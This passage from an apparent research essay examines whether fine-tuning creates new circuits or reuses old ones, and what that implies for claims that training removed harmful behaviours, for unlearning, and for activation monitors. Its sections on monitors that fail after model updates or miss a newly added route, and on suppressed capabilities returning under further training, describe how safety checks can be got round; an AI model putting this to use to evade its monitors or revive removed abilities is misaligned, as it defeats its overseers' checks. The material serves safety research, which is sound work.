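The experiment with eight dialogue turns shows that the base model already has some route from a conversation to these heads. Fine-tuning may have made the chat markers alone enough to activate that route, or it may have added a separate one. A direction computed from the effect of the dialogue turns also made the base model cave, on 62% of questions, and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.72 with the direction from fine-tuning. The similarity isn't strong evidence of a shared trigger, because the change that fine-tuning makes on ordinary, non-multiple-choice prompts was about as similar to the fine-tuning direction but made the model cave on only 28% of questions.

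Activation patching with a different pair of prompts could settle this. Researchers could patch between the chat and plain-text versions of the same hinted question in the tuned model, and between prompts with and without the dialogue turns in the base model. If the same early components carried the effect in both models, fine-tuning would have reused the trigger along with the mechanism. If the tuned model relied on components that don't carry the effect in the base model, the trigger would be new by the component criterion, even though the circuit it activates is old.

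## Why the criteria disagree about the same experiment

Four of the experiments described above show how much the verdict depends on the criterion. Prakash and colleagues studied objects in boxes, Wang and colleagues studied arithmetic, Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* examines the tendency to follow a hint. In the table, "authors' own" marks a conclusion the researchers draw themselves, restated in terms of the three criteria. "Inferred" marks a verdict their results support but they don't state. "Untested" means no experiment in the study bears on that criterion.

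| Experiment | Component criterion | Algorithm criterion | Feature criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking (objects in boxes) | Old, with added heads (authors' own) | Old (authors' own) | Old (inferred) |
| Arithmetic fine-tuning | New, because the edges changed (authors' own) | Untested | Untested |
| Backtracking | Untested | New (inferred) | Old (authors' own) |
| Cue-following (caving to hints) | Old (authors' own) | Old (inferred) | Untested |

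The inferred verdicts are the least secure. In the box study, the base model could use Goat's activations, but nobody identified the features in them. Ward and colleagues write of "new behavioral circuits" without saying which steps are new, and they acknowledge that most of the backtracking mechanism is unknown. For cue-following, the same heads cause the switched answers in base and tuned models, but nobody tested the heads' roles as thoroughly as in the box study.

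No study gives its own verdict on all three criteria, so most of the apparent disagreement is between verdicts in different columns. These can be compatible, since one model can have old features and new edges. The studies' own verdicts conflict only in the component column, where one study judged by heads and the other by edges.

### How closely we look

Prakash and colleagues tested the base circuit in Goat by disabling all the heads outside it. They left every MLP layer and every connection among the 72 remaining heads in place, so the test could not have shown whether fine-tuning changed which of these heads feed which others. Wang and colleagues counted edges, so their method detects that kind of change.

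*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how much this choice can matter. Each circuit was given a strict test, which kept only the edges the search had selected, and a loose test, which kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The same circuit could be up to 85 percentage points more accurate on the loose test.

A high score for an old circuit in a tuned model is therefore weaker evidence if the test leaves many unselected edges in place. The box study's test does this, but it still distinguishes the circuit from random sets of 72 heads, which scored about 0%.

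### Moving thresholds

Wang and colleagues kept the edges scoring above the 95th percentile, which they call a dynamic threshold. Suppose an edge scores 0.50 both before and after fine-tuning, but the cut-off rises from 0.48 to 0.53 because other edges have become more important. The edge then counts as deleted although its score has not changed.

How researchers measure a change also influences how they describe it. A list of edges can only gain or lose members, so comparing two lists yields "added" and "deleted" edges. *Many Biases, One Circuit* mostly measures how much a hint raises the probability of an answer, and it concludes that post-training changes "when and how strongly" models use the circuit. If it had compared the top eight heads at each checkpoint, it might well have found additions and deletions too.

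### Testing the old circuit or searching again

We can run the old circuit in the tuned model or search that model for a circuit from scratch. The box study did both, and also ran the new circuit in the base model. The full base model (Llama-7B) gets 66% right, and the full tuned model (Goat) gets 82%.

| Circuit found in | Accuracy when run in Llama-7B | Accuracy when run in Goat |
|---|---|---|
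| Llama-7B | 66% | 73% |
| Goat | 77% | 81% |

Goat seems to use an old mechanism, because the old circuit still accounts for most of its performance. But the new search found a circuit whose overlap with the old one is only about 0.28, which suggests a new mechanism. These results are compatible, because a model can keep a working mechanism even if other heads score higher in a search.

Goat's circuit also works in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning didn't build it. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations rather than arithmetic, the circuit gets 76% right, compared with 67% for the full model. A failure in the base model would have been harder to interpret, because the circuit's steps might not have existed yet, or some of its weights might just have been too small.

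An old circuit that keeps working may still be a poor predictor of which parts of the model training will change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, criticise methods that locate a mechanism in the current model and then train only the parts that make it up. They argue that a mechanism found in the current weights is always out of date for the model that training will produce. This doesn't contradict the box study, since fine-tuning can improve a behaviour by changing parts outside the circuit that used to matter most.

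### Which prompts define the task

Two circuits can also differ because the researchers worded the task differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports an extreme case in GPT-2 small, where the task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject in sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. A researcher who used one group for the base model and the other for the tuned model would find a "new" circuit even if the two models had identical weights.

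Using the same prompts for both models doesn't fully solve this, because the models may differ in how well they follow the prompts. At least some of Wang and colleagues' arithmetic prompts begin with an instruction to calculate the result "and provide only the final answer". Pythia's base model was not trained to follow instructions, so some of its wrong answers may come from the format rather than bad arithmetic. If so, fine-tuning would also teach the format, and some of the changed edges might belong to a trigger like the one that makes Llama follow hints in chat format. Putting a few solved problems before each question would show how many of the base model's errors come from the format.

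Whether a circuit counts as new also depends on what we include in the behaviour. In one *Many Biases, One Circuit* test, a user challenges a correct answer and the model withdraws it. Patching the reader and writer heads reversed 75% of the withdrawals in Gemma 2 2B but 44% in Llama 3.1 8B. If we count such withdrawals as the same behaviour as following a hint, the old circuit explains less of that behaviour, and a new circuit could explain more of it.

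### What a model's difference from itself would be

We can't tell how much of the difference between two circuits comes from training and how much from the sample of prompts unless we also compare circuits found in the same model with different samples. Méloux and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is.

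*Demystifying Variance* drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts, found a circuit for each sample, and calculated the overlap for all six pairs of circuits. Doing the same in both a base and a tuned model would provide the missing baseline, the overlap within each model. Researchers could then check whether the overlap between the models is clearly lower.

A method should also find a difference when there is one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the search then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The same method found no difference in function between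 copying common tokens and copying rare ones, and this test makes that finding more credible.

In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, and 357 of its top 1,000. But they report the effect of fine-tuning as a change rate over ten checkpoints, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning altered the addition circuit more than switching from addition to multiplication would.

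### An old path plus an added path

Better measurements would settle many of these disagreements, but one problem would remain even if we knew every weight exactly. Suppose a connection multiplies its input x by w before fine-tuning and by w′ afterwards. Then

w′x = wx + (w′ − w)x

In the equation w′x = wx + (w′ − w)x, the left side describes one connection with a changed weight. The right side describes the old connection, unchanged, and a new connection beside it with weight w′ − w. The two sides are equal for every x, so no measurement of the output can distinguish the two descriptions. This also holds when w and w′ are matrices.

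In the network with two detectors, fine-tuning changed y = 1.0a + 0.1b to y = 0.1a + 1.0b. We can call this a reweighting, with the edge from a at a tenth of its old strength and the edge from b at ten times its old strength. Or we can write

0.1a + 1.0b = (1.0a + 0.1b) + 0.9(b − a)

and say that the old circuit is fully intact and that fine-tuning added a new circuit, which compares the two detectors.

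LoRA stores the added term in separate matrices, but this doesn't settle whether the mechanism is new. Deleting those matrices restores the base model exactly, but so does subtracting w′ − w from a model whose weights were all trained. We can also merge the LoRA matrices into the original weights without changing any output. Goat's training used LoRA and FLoat's did not, yet the base circuit works about equally well in both, so it would be odd to call the mechanism new in one and old in the other because of how a file stores the weights.

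Two further tests help decide when "added circuit" is a good description. The first is whether we can disable the added part by removing whole components or edges while leaving the old part in place. The second is whether we can say what the added part does without mentioning the old part. Jain and colleagues' wrapper passes both tests, because a few neurons implement it and its rule is "add one". The term 0.9(b − a) fails the first, because it uses the same two edges as the old circuit. If fine-tuning only doubles a head's output, the added term fails both, because it is an exact copy of the old one.

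### What TuCo can and cannot decide

Nuti and colleagues turn this kind of split, made layer by layer, into a measurement, the tuning contribution or TuCo. Let P be the sum of what the base model's layers would have added, given the same inputs, and F the sum of the differences in the tuned model, both at the last token of the prompt. Then

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖F‖ is the size of F, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An untuned copy of the base model gets exactly 0, so TuCo doesn't have the baseline problem of circuit searches.

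TuCo is useful for comparing how much fine-tuning affects one model on different prompts. In eight of nine models, a random chat had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training) generally lowered TuCo. In Llama 2 7B, prompts that got past the model's refusals had a lower TuCo than the others 83% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the attack text itself, since many of the other prompts contained no attack.

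The difference terms also affect behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made them 25% larger in every layer, Llama 2 13B's agreement with statements of Christian belief rose by 24%.

TuCo doesn't show whether fine-tuning built a circuit. Suppose a base layer adds x and the tuned layer adds −x, as in an example Nuti and colleagues discuss. The difference is −2x, so TuCo for this layer alone is 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. One head may have reversed its output, or the old head may still add x while a previously silent head now adds −2x. TuCo is the same in both cases, but disabling the old head would distinguish them, because the layer would then add nothing in the first case and −2x in the second.

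TuCo can be 0 even when fine-tuning changed the model. The formula adds up the differences across layers before measuring their size, so a change in one layer can cancel a change in another.

### Wang against Prakash

Judged by components alone, the box study, which reports an old mechanism, may have found more change than Wang and colleagues' study, which reports a new circuit, though their methods differ too much for an exact comparison. In the box study, Goat's circuit lacks a quarter of the base circuit's heads, and it also gained components. Prakash and colleagues write that fine-tuning "is inserting additional components to the circuitry". Wang and colleagues found that most components stayed, but they present their result as a contrast with the box study, whose circuits they describe as only gaining components.

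Much of the dispute comes from the word "new". Prakash and colleagues say that fine-tuning enhanced a mechanism because the heads kept their roles, which is a claim about the algorithm. They also found that the four groups of heads are connected the same way in Goat as in the base model, but they didn't compare the edges between individual heads. Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning formed a new circuit because many edges changed, but they didn't test what the components do. Neither team measured what the other based its conclusion on, so both conclusions could be correct.

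There is also a real conflict about tasks that the base model does badly. Prakash and colleagues argue that a tuned model shows how its base model does a task, and that this is especially valuable when the base model struggles with the task. Wang and colleagues argue that findings from tasks the base model already does well may not apply to tasks it does badly. Pythia mostly got addition and subtraction up to 300 wrong before fine-tuning, so the two positions lead to different expectations about whether the tuned model follows the base model's steps.

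Neither study has the evidence to settle this. Llama-7B already got most of the box problems right, so it is a poor test of what happens when a model does poorly on a task. Wang and colleagues chose hard tasks, but a change in a circuit's edges doesn't show that the steps of its computation changed.

Researchers could run role tests on Pythia by patching the operands, the operation or a carried digit from one sum to another. They could start with the base model on sums it gets right, then test the tuned model on those sums and on sums the base model gets wrong. If the same components carried the same quantities throughout, Prakash and colleagues' expectation would hold for this task despite the changed edges. If the tuned model computed different quantities, that would justify Wang and colleagues' doubts.

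### What a claim of novelty should specify

Anyone who reports that fine-tuning created a new mechanism, or only reused an old one, should state:

- the behaviour, described so that it covers both models, and the exact prompts and their format
- the criterion, and whether it applies to heads, edges, directions or the variables of a particular algorithm
- how well each model's circuit works in the other model, as well as the overlap between them
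- the threshold, and how far it can move before the verdict changes
- how much two searches of the same model differ, and whether the method detects a difference between mechanisms known to be distinct
- what result would have led to the opposite verdict.

The last item matters because "old circuit plus added circuit" fits every possible result. Pandere and colleagues come closest to meeting it, because they set their cut-offs for high and low overlap in advance.

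The box study already provides much of this, including tests of each model's circuit in the other model. But Prakash and colleagues don't report repeating either circuit search on new prompts, so we don't know how much of the difference between the circuits is noise.

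## Which criterion a claim of removed behaviour needs

Whether a mechanism is old or new matters for safety because people draw conclusions from it. After fine-tuning, a developer might make any of the claims below, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | Most relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Training removed the behaviour | No input in a stated range brings it back, even after a stated amount of further training | None is sufficient |
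| Disabling this circuit removes the behaviour | Nothing outside the circuit can do the same job in the tuned model | Component, with the algorithm criterion to spot duplicates |
| A monitor built on the base model's features still works | The tuned model represents the property along a similar direction | Feature, in the sense of the vehicle |
| One fix covers several behaviours | All of them depend on the part that the fix changes, and none has another route | Component or feature, depending on the fix |

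A claim that a behaviour has been removed is the hardest to establish because it concerns what a model could do, while all three criteria describe how it works now.

### Preference training against toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations for the training. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

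To find out where the toxicity came from, they trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for MLP neurons that write in nearly the same direction. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and each m measures how strongly the current input activates the corresponding neuron. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 vectors closest to the probe's direction. The closest ones mostly raise the scores of insults and obscenities.

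After DPO, every parameter still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, and the toxic vectors had hardly changed, but their activations had fallen. Tiny changes across many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues made a handful of these neurons respond much more strongly, toxicity rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it.

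The mechanism is old by the feature criterion, because the toxic vectors still promote the same words. It is also old by the component criterion if we compare weights. But a circuit search that keeps only the components with the largest effects might drop the less active neurons, making the circuit look as if it had gone. Whether the mechanism is old by the algorithm criterion depends on whether the shift counts as an extra step, as it did for the wrapper in the letter-counting networks. None of these criteria measures how much toxicity remains, which is half the original level.

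A cosine similarity above 0.99 can't show that two models compute the same thing, since changes this small were enough to halve toxicity. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic training examples by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons, so DPO on toxic text from other sources might have affected different neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee later co-authored a reanalysis that disputes part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then gave the toxic neurons in each original model their average activation from the DPO model, and measured how much of the fall in toxicity this reproduced. (Their scores come from a different toxicity classifier.)

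| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

DPO slightly shifted activations throughout the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons then pushed less towards toxicity, or more against it, and the others did the reverse. Patching all the neurons that had moved in the less toxic direction reproduced 85% to 121% of the fall in toxicity. These figures are high partly because Yang and colleagues chose only neurons that had moved in that direction and left out the ones that partly cancel them. The patches also used averages over all prompts, so they could understate the effect of neurons that matter on only a few.

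The two sets of results are compatible because toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when strongly activated, even though reducing their activation was not the main reason toxicity fell. The experiment that restored toxicity didn't simply reverse what DPO had done, because it made the neurons respond far more strongly than they had in the original GPT-2.

The reanalysis matters most for the claim that disabling a circuit removes a behaviour. In Llama and Gemma, lowering the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO level barely reduced toxicity. Deleting the neurons might reduce it more, but it is not safe to assume that this would remove the behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that because the change is spread so thinly, small disruptions almost anywhere in the model might bring toxicity back. This is a plausible conjecture, but the patching experiments did not measure it.

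### When the old mechanism is still there

An intact mechanism is a good reason to doubt that training removed a behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour can still occur. Suppose a network answers yes whenever a detector is 1. Fine-tuning breaks the detector, so that it is always 0, but leaves everything after it unchanged. Patching in a 1 still produces a yes, but no input does. The behaviour is gone if the claim covers only inputs, but it may not be if the claim also covers further training, which might repair the detector quickly.

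*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that compress a list of attributes and then report which ones are present. After training a network to stop reporting one attribute, we might find that the output for that attribute is small, that a simple change makes the attribute readable again, or that it contributes less inside the network. Any of these can occur without the others. Some apparent recoveries are false. In one group of networks, restoring a single saved parameter brought back correct detection, while another change to the output gave wrong answers when the attribute was absent. A test of whether a behaviour has returned should therefore include cases where it should not occur.

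Researchers have found much the same with unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget something. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 of them on image classifiers. Most changed the final decision but preserved the relevant features in earlier layers. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a Llama 3.1 model, methods that raise the model's error on the target material barely changed the traces of that material in the activations.

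However, a model can have a feature without having the related capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from scratch on data with medical content filtered out. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, yet a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, and Rathi and Radford suspect that they mainly separate familiar from unfamiliar tokens.

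"Medical" would count as present under the feature criterion even in a model that had learned very little medicine. Evidence that a feature survived unlearning is therefore much stronger if the feature is clearer in the unlearned model than in a model that never saw the material.

### When the old mechanism is missing

The absence of an old circuit proves little either, because other components may be able to do the same job, and a model can contain several circuits for the same task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, in the task of choosing between two names. The margin between the right and wrong name is originally 2.57, and disabling the model's three main name-mover heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

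Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if we measure single components only in the intact model. They therefore measure each head twice:

growth = effect of disabling the head once the main heads are gone − its effect while they are present

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher who claims that disabling a circuit is enough to remove a behaviour should run this kind of test on the tuned model, since fine-tuning may have added backups that the base model lacked.

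Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many compensating components are counterweights rather than backups. A counterweight opposes the main component all the time. Suppose the main component adds 10 to the right answer's score, a counterweight subtracts 60% of that, and the rest of the network adds 5, for a total of 9. If we delete the main component, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, and the total becomes 5. The score falls by 4 instead of 10, even though no dormant component has become active.

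Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, chosen by the words their weights promote or suppress, in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Some directions had no effect on the answer in the intact model, and others worked against it. The same could be true of some "toxic" neurons, since Lee and colleagues also selected them by their weights. They did check that subtracting toxic vectors from the last layer reduces toxicity, but this tests the direction, not whether a particular neuron supplies it.

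A search for backups can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit's edges in four models and running the same circuit search on what was left. The new circuits had almost zero faithfulness. This supports the claim that the original circuit was necessary, though a backup could still be spread over many more edges or appear only with other prompts.

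### Judging removal by whether the behaviour returns

One could object that whether a mechanism is old or new doesn't matter for removal. If a harmful behaviour returns after ten steps of training, the people it harms won't care whether those steps reactivated an old circuit or built a new one. On this view, a removal claim should state which inputs and how much further training it covers, and the only relevant evidence is whether the behaviour returns under those conditions.

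*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) expresses this as a worst case. Leaving out a detail about numerical precision, the requirement is

M(a, f) ≤ τ for every a and every f

where a is any way of altering the model within a fixed budget, f is any of a set of test formats, and M is the resulting score on the unwanted task. The model's other abilities must also stay within a set limit of their old level, since we could otherwise meet the requirement by destroying the model.

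With enough training almost any behaviour can be taught, so the budget needs a reference point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that restoring a removed capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. We can write this as a ratio:

R = training needed to restore the behaviour ÷ training needed by a model that never learned it

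An R far below 1 suggests that something useful survived. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar reference, an "oracle model" trained on data with everything directly related to the capability removed. It also tries several learning rates and keeps the one that restores the most capability, because a poorly chosen run could make removal look better than it is.

Some definitions of unlearning concern data rather than behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for making a model approximately equivalent to one retrained without the data to be removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs. A model could meet the data definition and still behave badly if it learns the same behaviour from the remaining data. For safety,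 the retrained model is therefore more useful as a comparison than as a goal.

The behavioural view is right about what a removal claim means. If a direct test shows that the behaviour returns, the circuit's history can't rescue the claim. But nobody can try every input and every kind of further training, and mechanistic evidence helps to decide what to try next. The letter-counting networks with a wrapper had an R of about 0.67, measured by the steps they needed to relearn their old task. That might pass for substantial removal, yet deleting a few neurons was enough to restore the old ability. A defender of the behavioural view can include such edits in the budget, but someone has to think of them first, and looking for the old mechanism is a good way to find them.

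### Models that never learned the behaviour

Several recent studies provide the comparison that R requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did much worse than a model trained on all the data when tested on proxy knowledge, which is related to such threats but harmless in itself. They showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

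The researchers compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a method applied after pretraining that tries to scramble a model's processing of harmful text. Both reduced proxy knowledge at first. When trained further on relevant text, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge was suppressed after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

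The recovery after training on unrelated text is the best evidence here that suppression left the knowledge in place. Unrelated text can't plausibly teach the knowledge, so what returned must already have been in the model. A fast recovery after training on relevant text is weaker evidence, because that training could have taught the knowledge again.

However, a model can regain its score without regaining the knowledge. Optimised changes to the activations made the filtered models better at multiple-choice questions, but not at a version that scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. On the original benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. Without the filtered models as a control, researchers could easily have mistaken these tricks for hidden knowledge.

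Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's representations of the unwanted material towards a random vector. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, RMU at first damaged predictions of medical text considerably more than filtering did. But the RMU model then needed 13 times less training to match a normal model than the model with medical tokens removed did. RMU would therefore have scored better on a test of current behaviour, even though its effect was easier to reverse.

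Filtering isn't the most that training can achieve. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents and also trained the model, at intervals throughout pretraining, to predict some of those documents badly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match the predictions of an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Relative to document filtering |
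|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 | 20.4 |

RMU looks better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had not been trained on the medical documents.

R alone can't show that a mechanism is absent, because the ratio depends both on what the model has kept and on how hard it is to train. A model can't have less than none of an ability, so an R of 20 can't reflect only what the model kept. A model that kept an ability but resisted training could also score above 1. For someone worried about misuse, that resistance is valuable in itself.

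Filtered models are also a better comparison for knowledge than for many behaviours. Developers can leave medical documents out of the training data and still get a fluent model. It is much less clear what to leave out to get a model that never learned to follow a misleading hint, since following hints may develop from the general ability to use information in a prompt.

### Monitors trained before fine-tuning

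A monitor is often a linear probe that reads a particular direction in the model's activations to detect a property such as "this request is harmful". It can therefore fail after an update even if the model still represents the property. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models and applied them unchanged after further updates. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA or a variant of it, but in at most about 3% of cases after storing the weights at lower precision.

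In most cases the updated models still contained the information but represented it differently (the same content in a new vehicle, in the terms used earlier). New probes trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, and mapping the new activations back onto the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for four base models and two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A rotation of 35° alone would preserve about 82% of the separation between the groups, which can be enough to tell them apart if they started far apart.

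The two studies' results agree on XSTest, a set of prompts that Tsatsos used and that Duan used for one of four monitors. Duan's XSTest monitor was the most stable of the four, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a monitor of private information. The survival of a probe for one property is therefore poor evidence that a probe for another will survive.

Fine-tuning can also destroy the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes both outcomes. Ordinary further training reduced the accuracy of old probes almost to chance within 1,500 steps, but realigning the probes let them read the information again. With a different training objective, even freshly trained probes lost accuracy, so the information was gone. Retraining the probe is a more direct check than using a crosscoder, which can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model.

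An unchanged AUC doesn't guarantee a working monitor. AUC depends only on how the examples rank, so it stays the same if all the scores shift upwards together, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off may then raise many false alarms. A monitor meant to predict what the model will do also works only if the behaviour still depends on the feature. If fine-tuning adds a second route to the behaviour that doesn't use the feature, the probe can remain accurate on the old cases and miss all the cases produced by the new route.

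### One fix for several behaviours

Evidence that several behaviours share components partly supports a claim that one fix covers them all. The heads that respond to four kinds of misleading hint come fairly close to being such shared components. But the fix must also change something each behaviour needs, and a behaviour that looks similar may rely on other components, as giving in to "Are you sure?" largely does.

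O'Brien and colleagues found a clear case of a second route. Their filtered models had little proxy knowledge, but they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had kept the models from storing the facts but left intact their general ability to find an answer in a text. Circuit Breaking did block these answers, presumably because it disrupts processing of the topic wherever the facts come from. Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking protected against more kinds of test than either method alone, but no model withstood further training together with a supplied passage.
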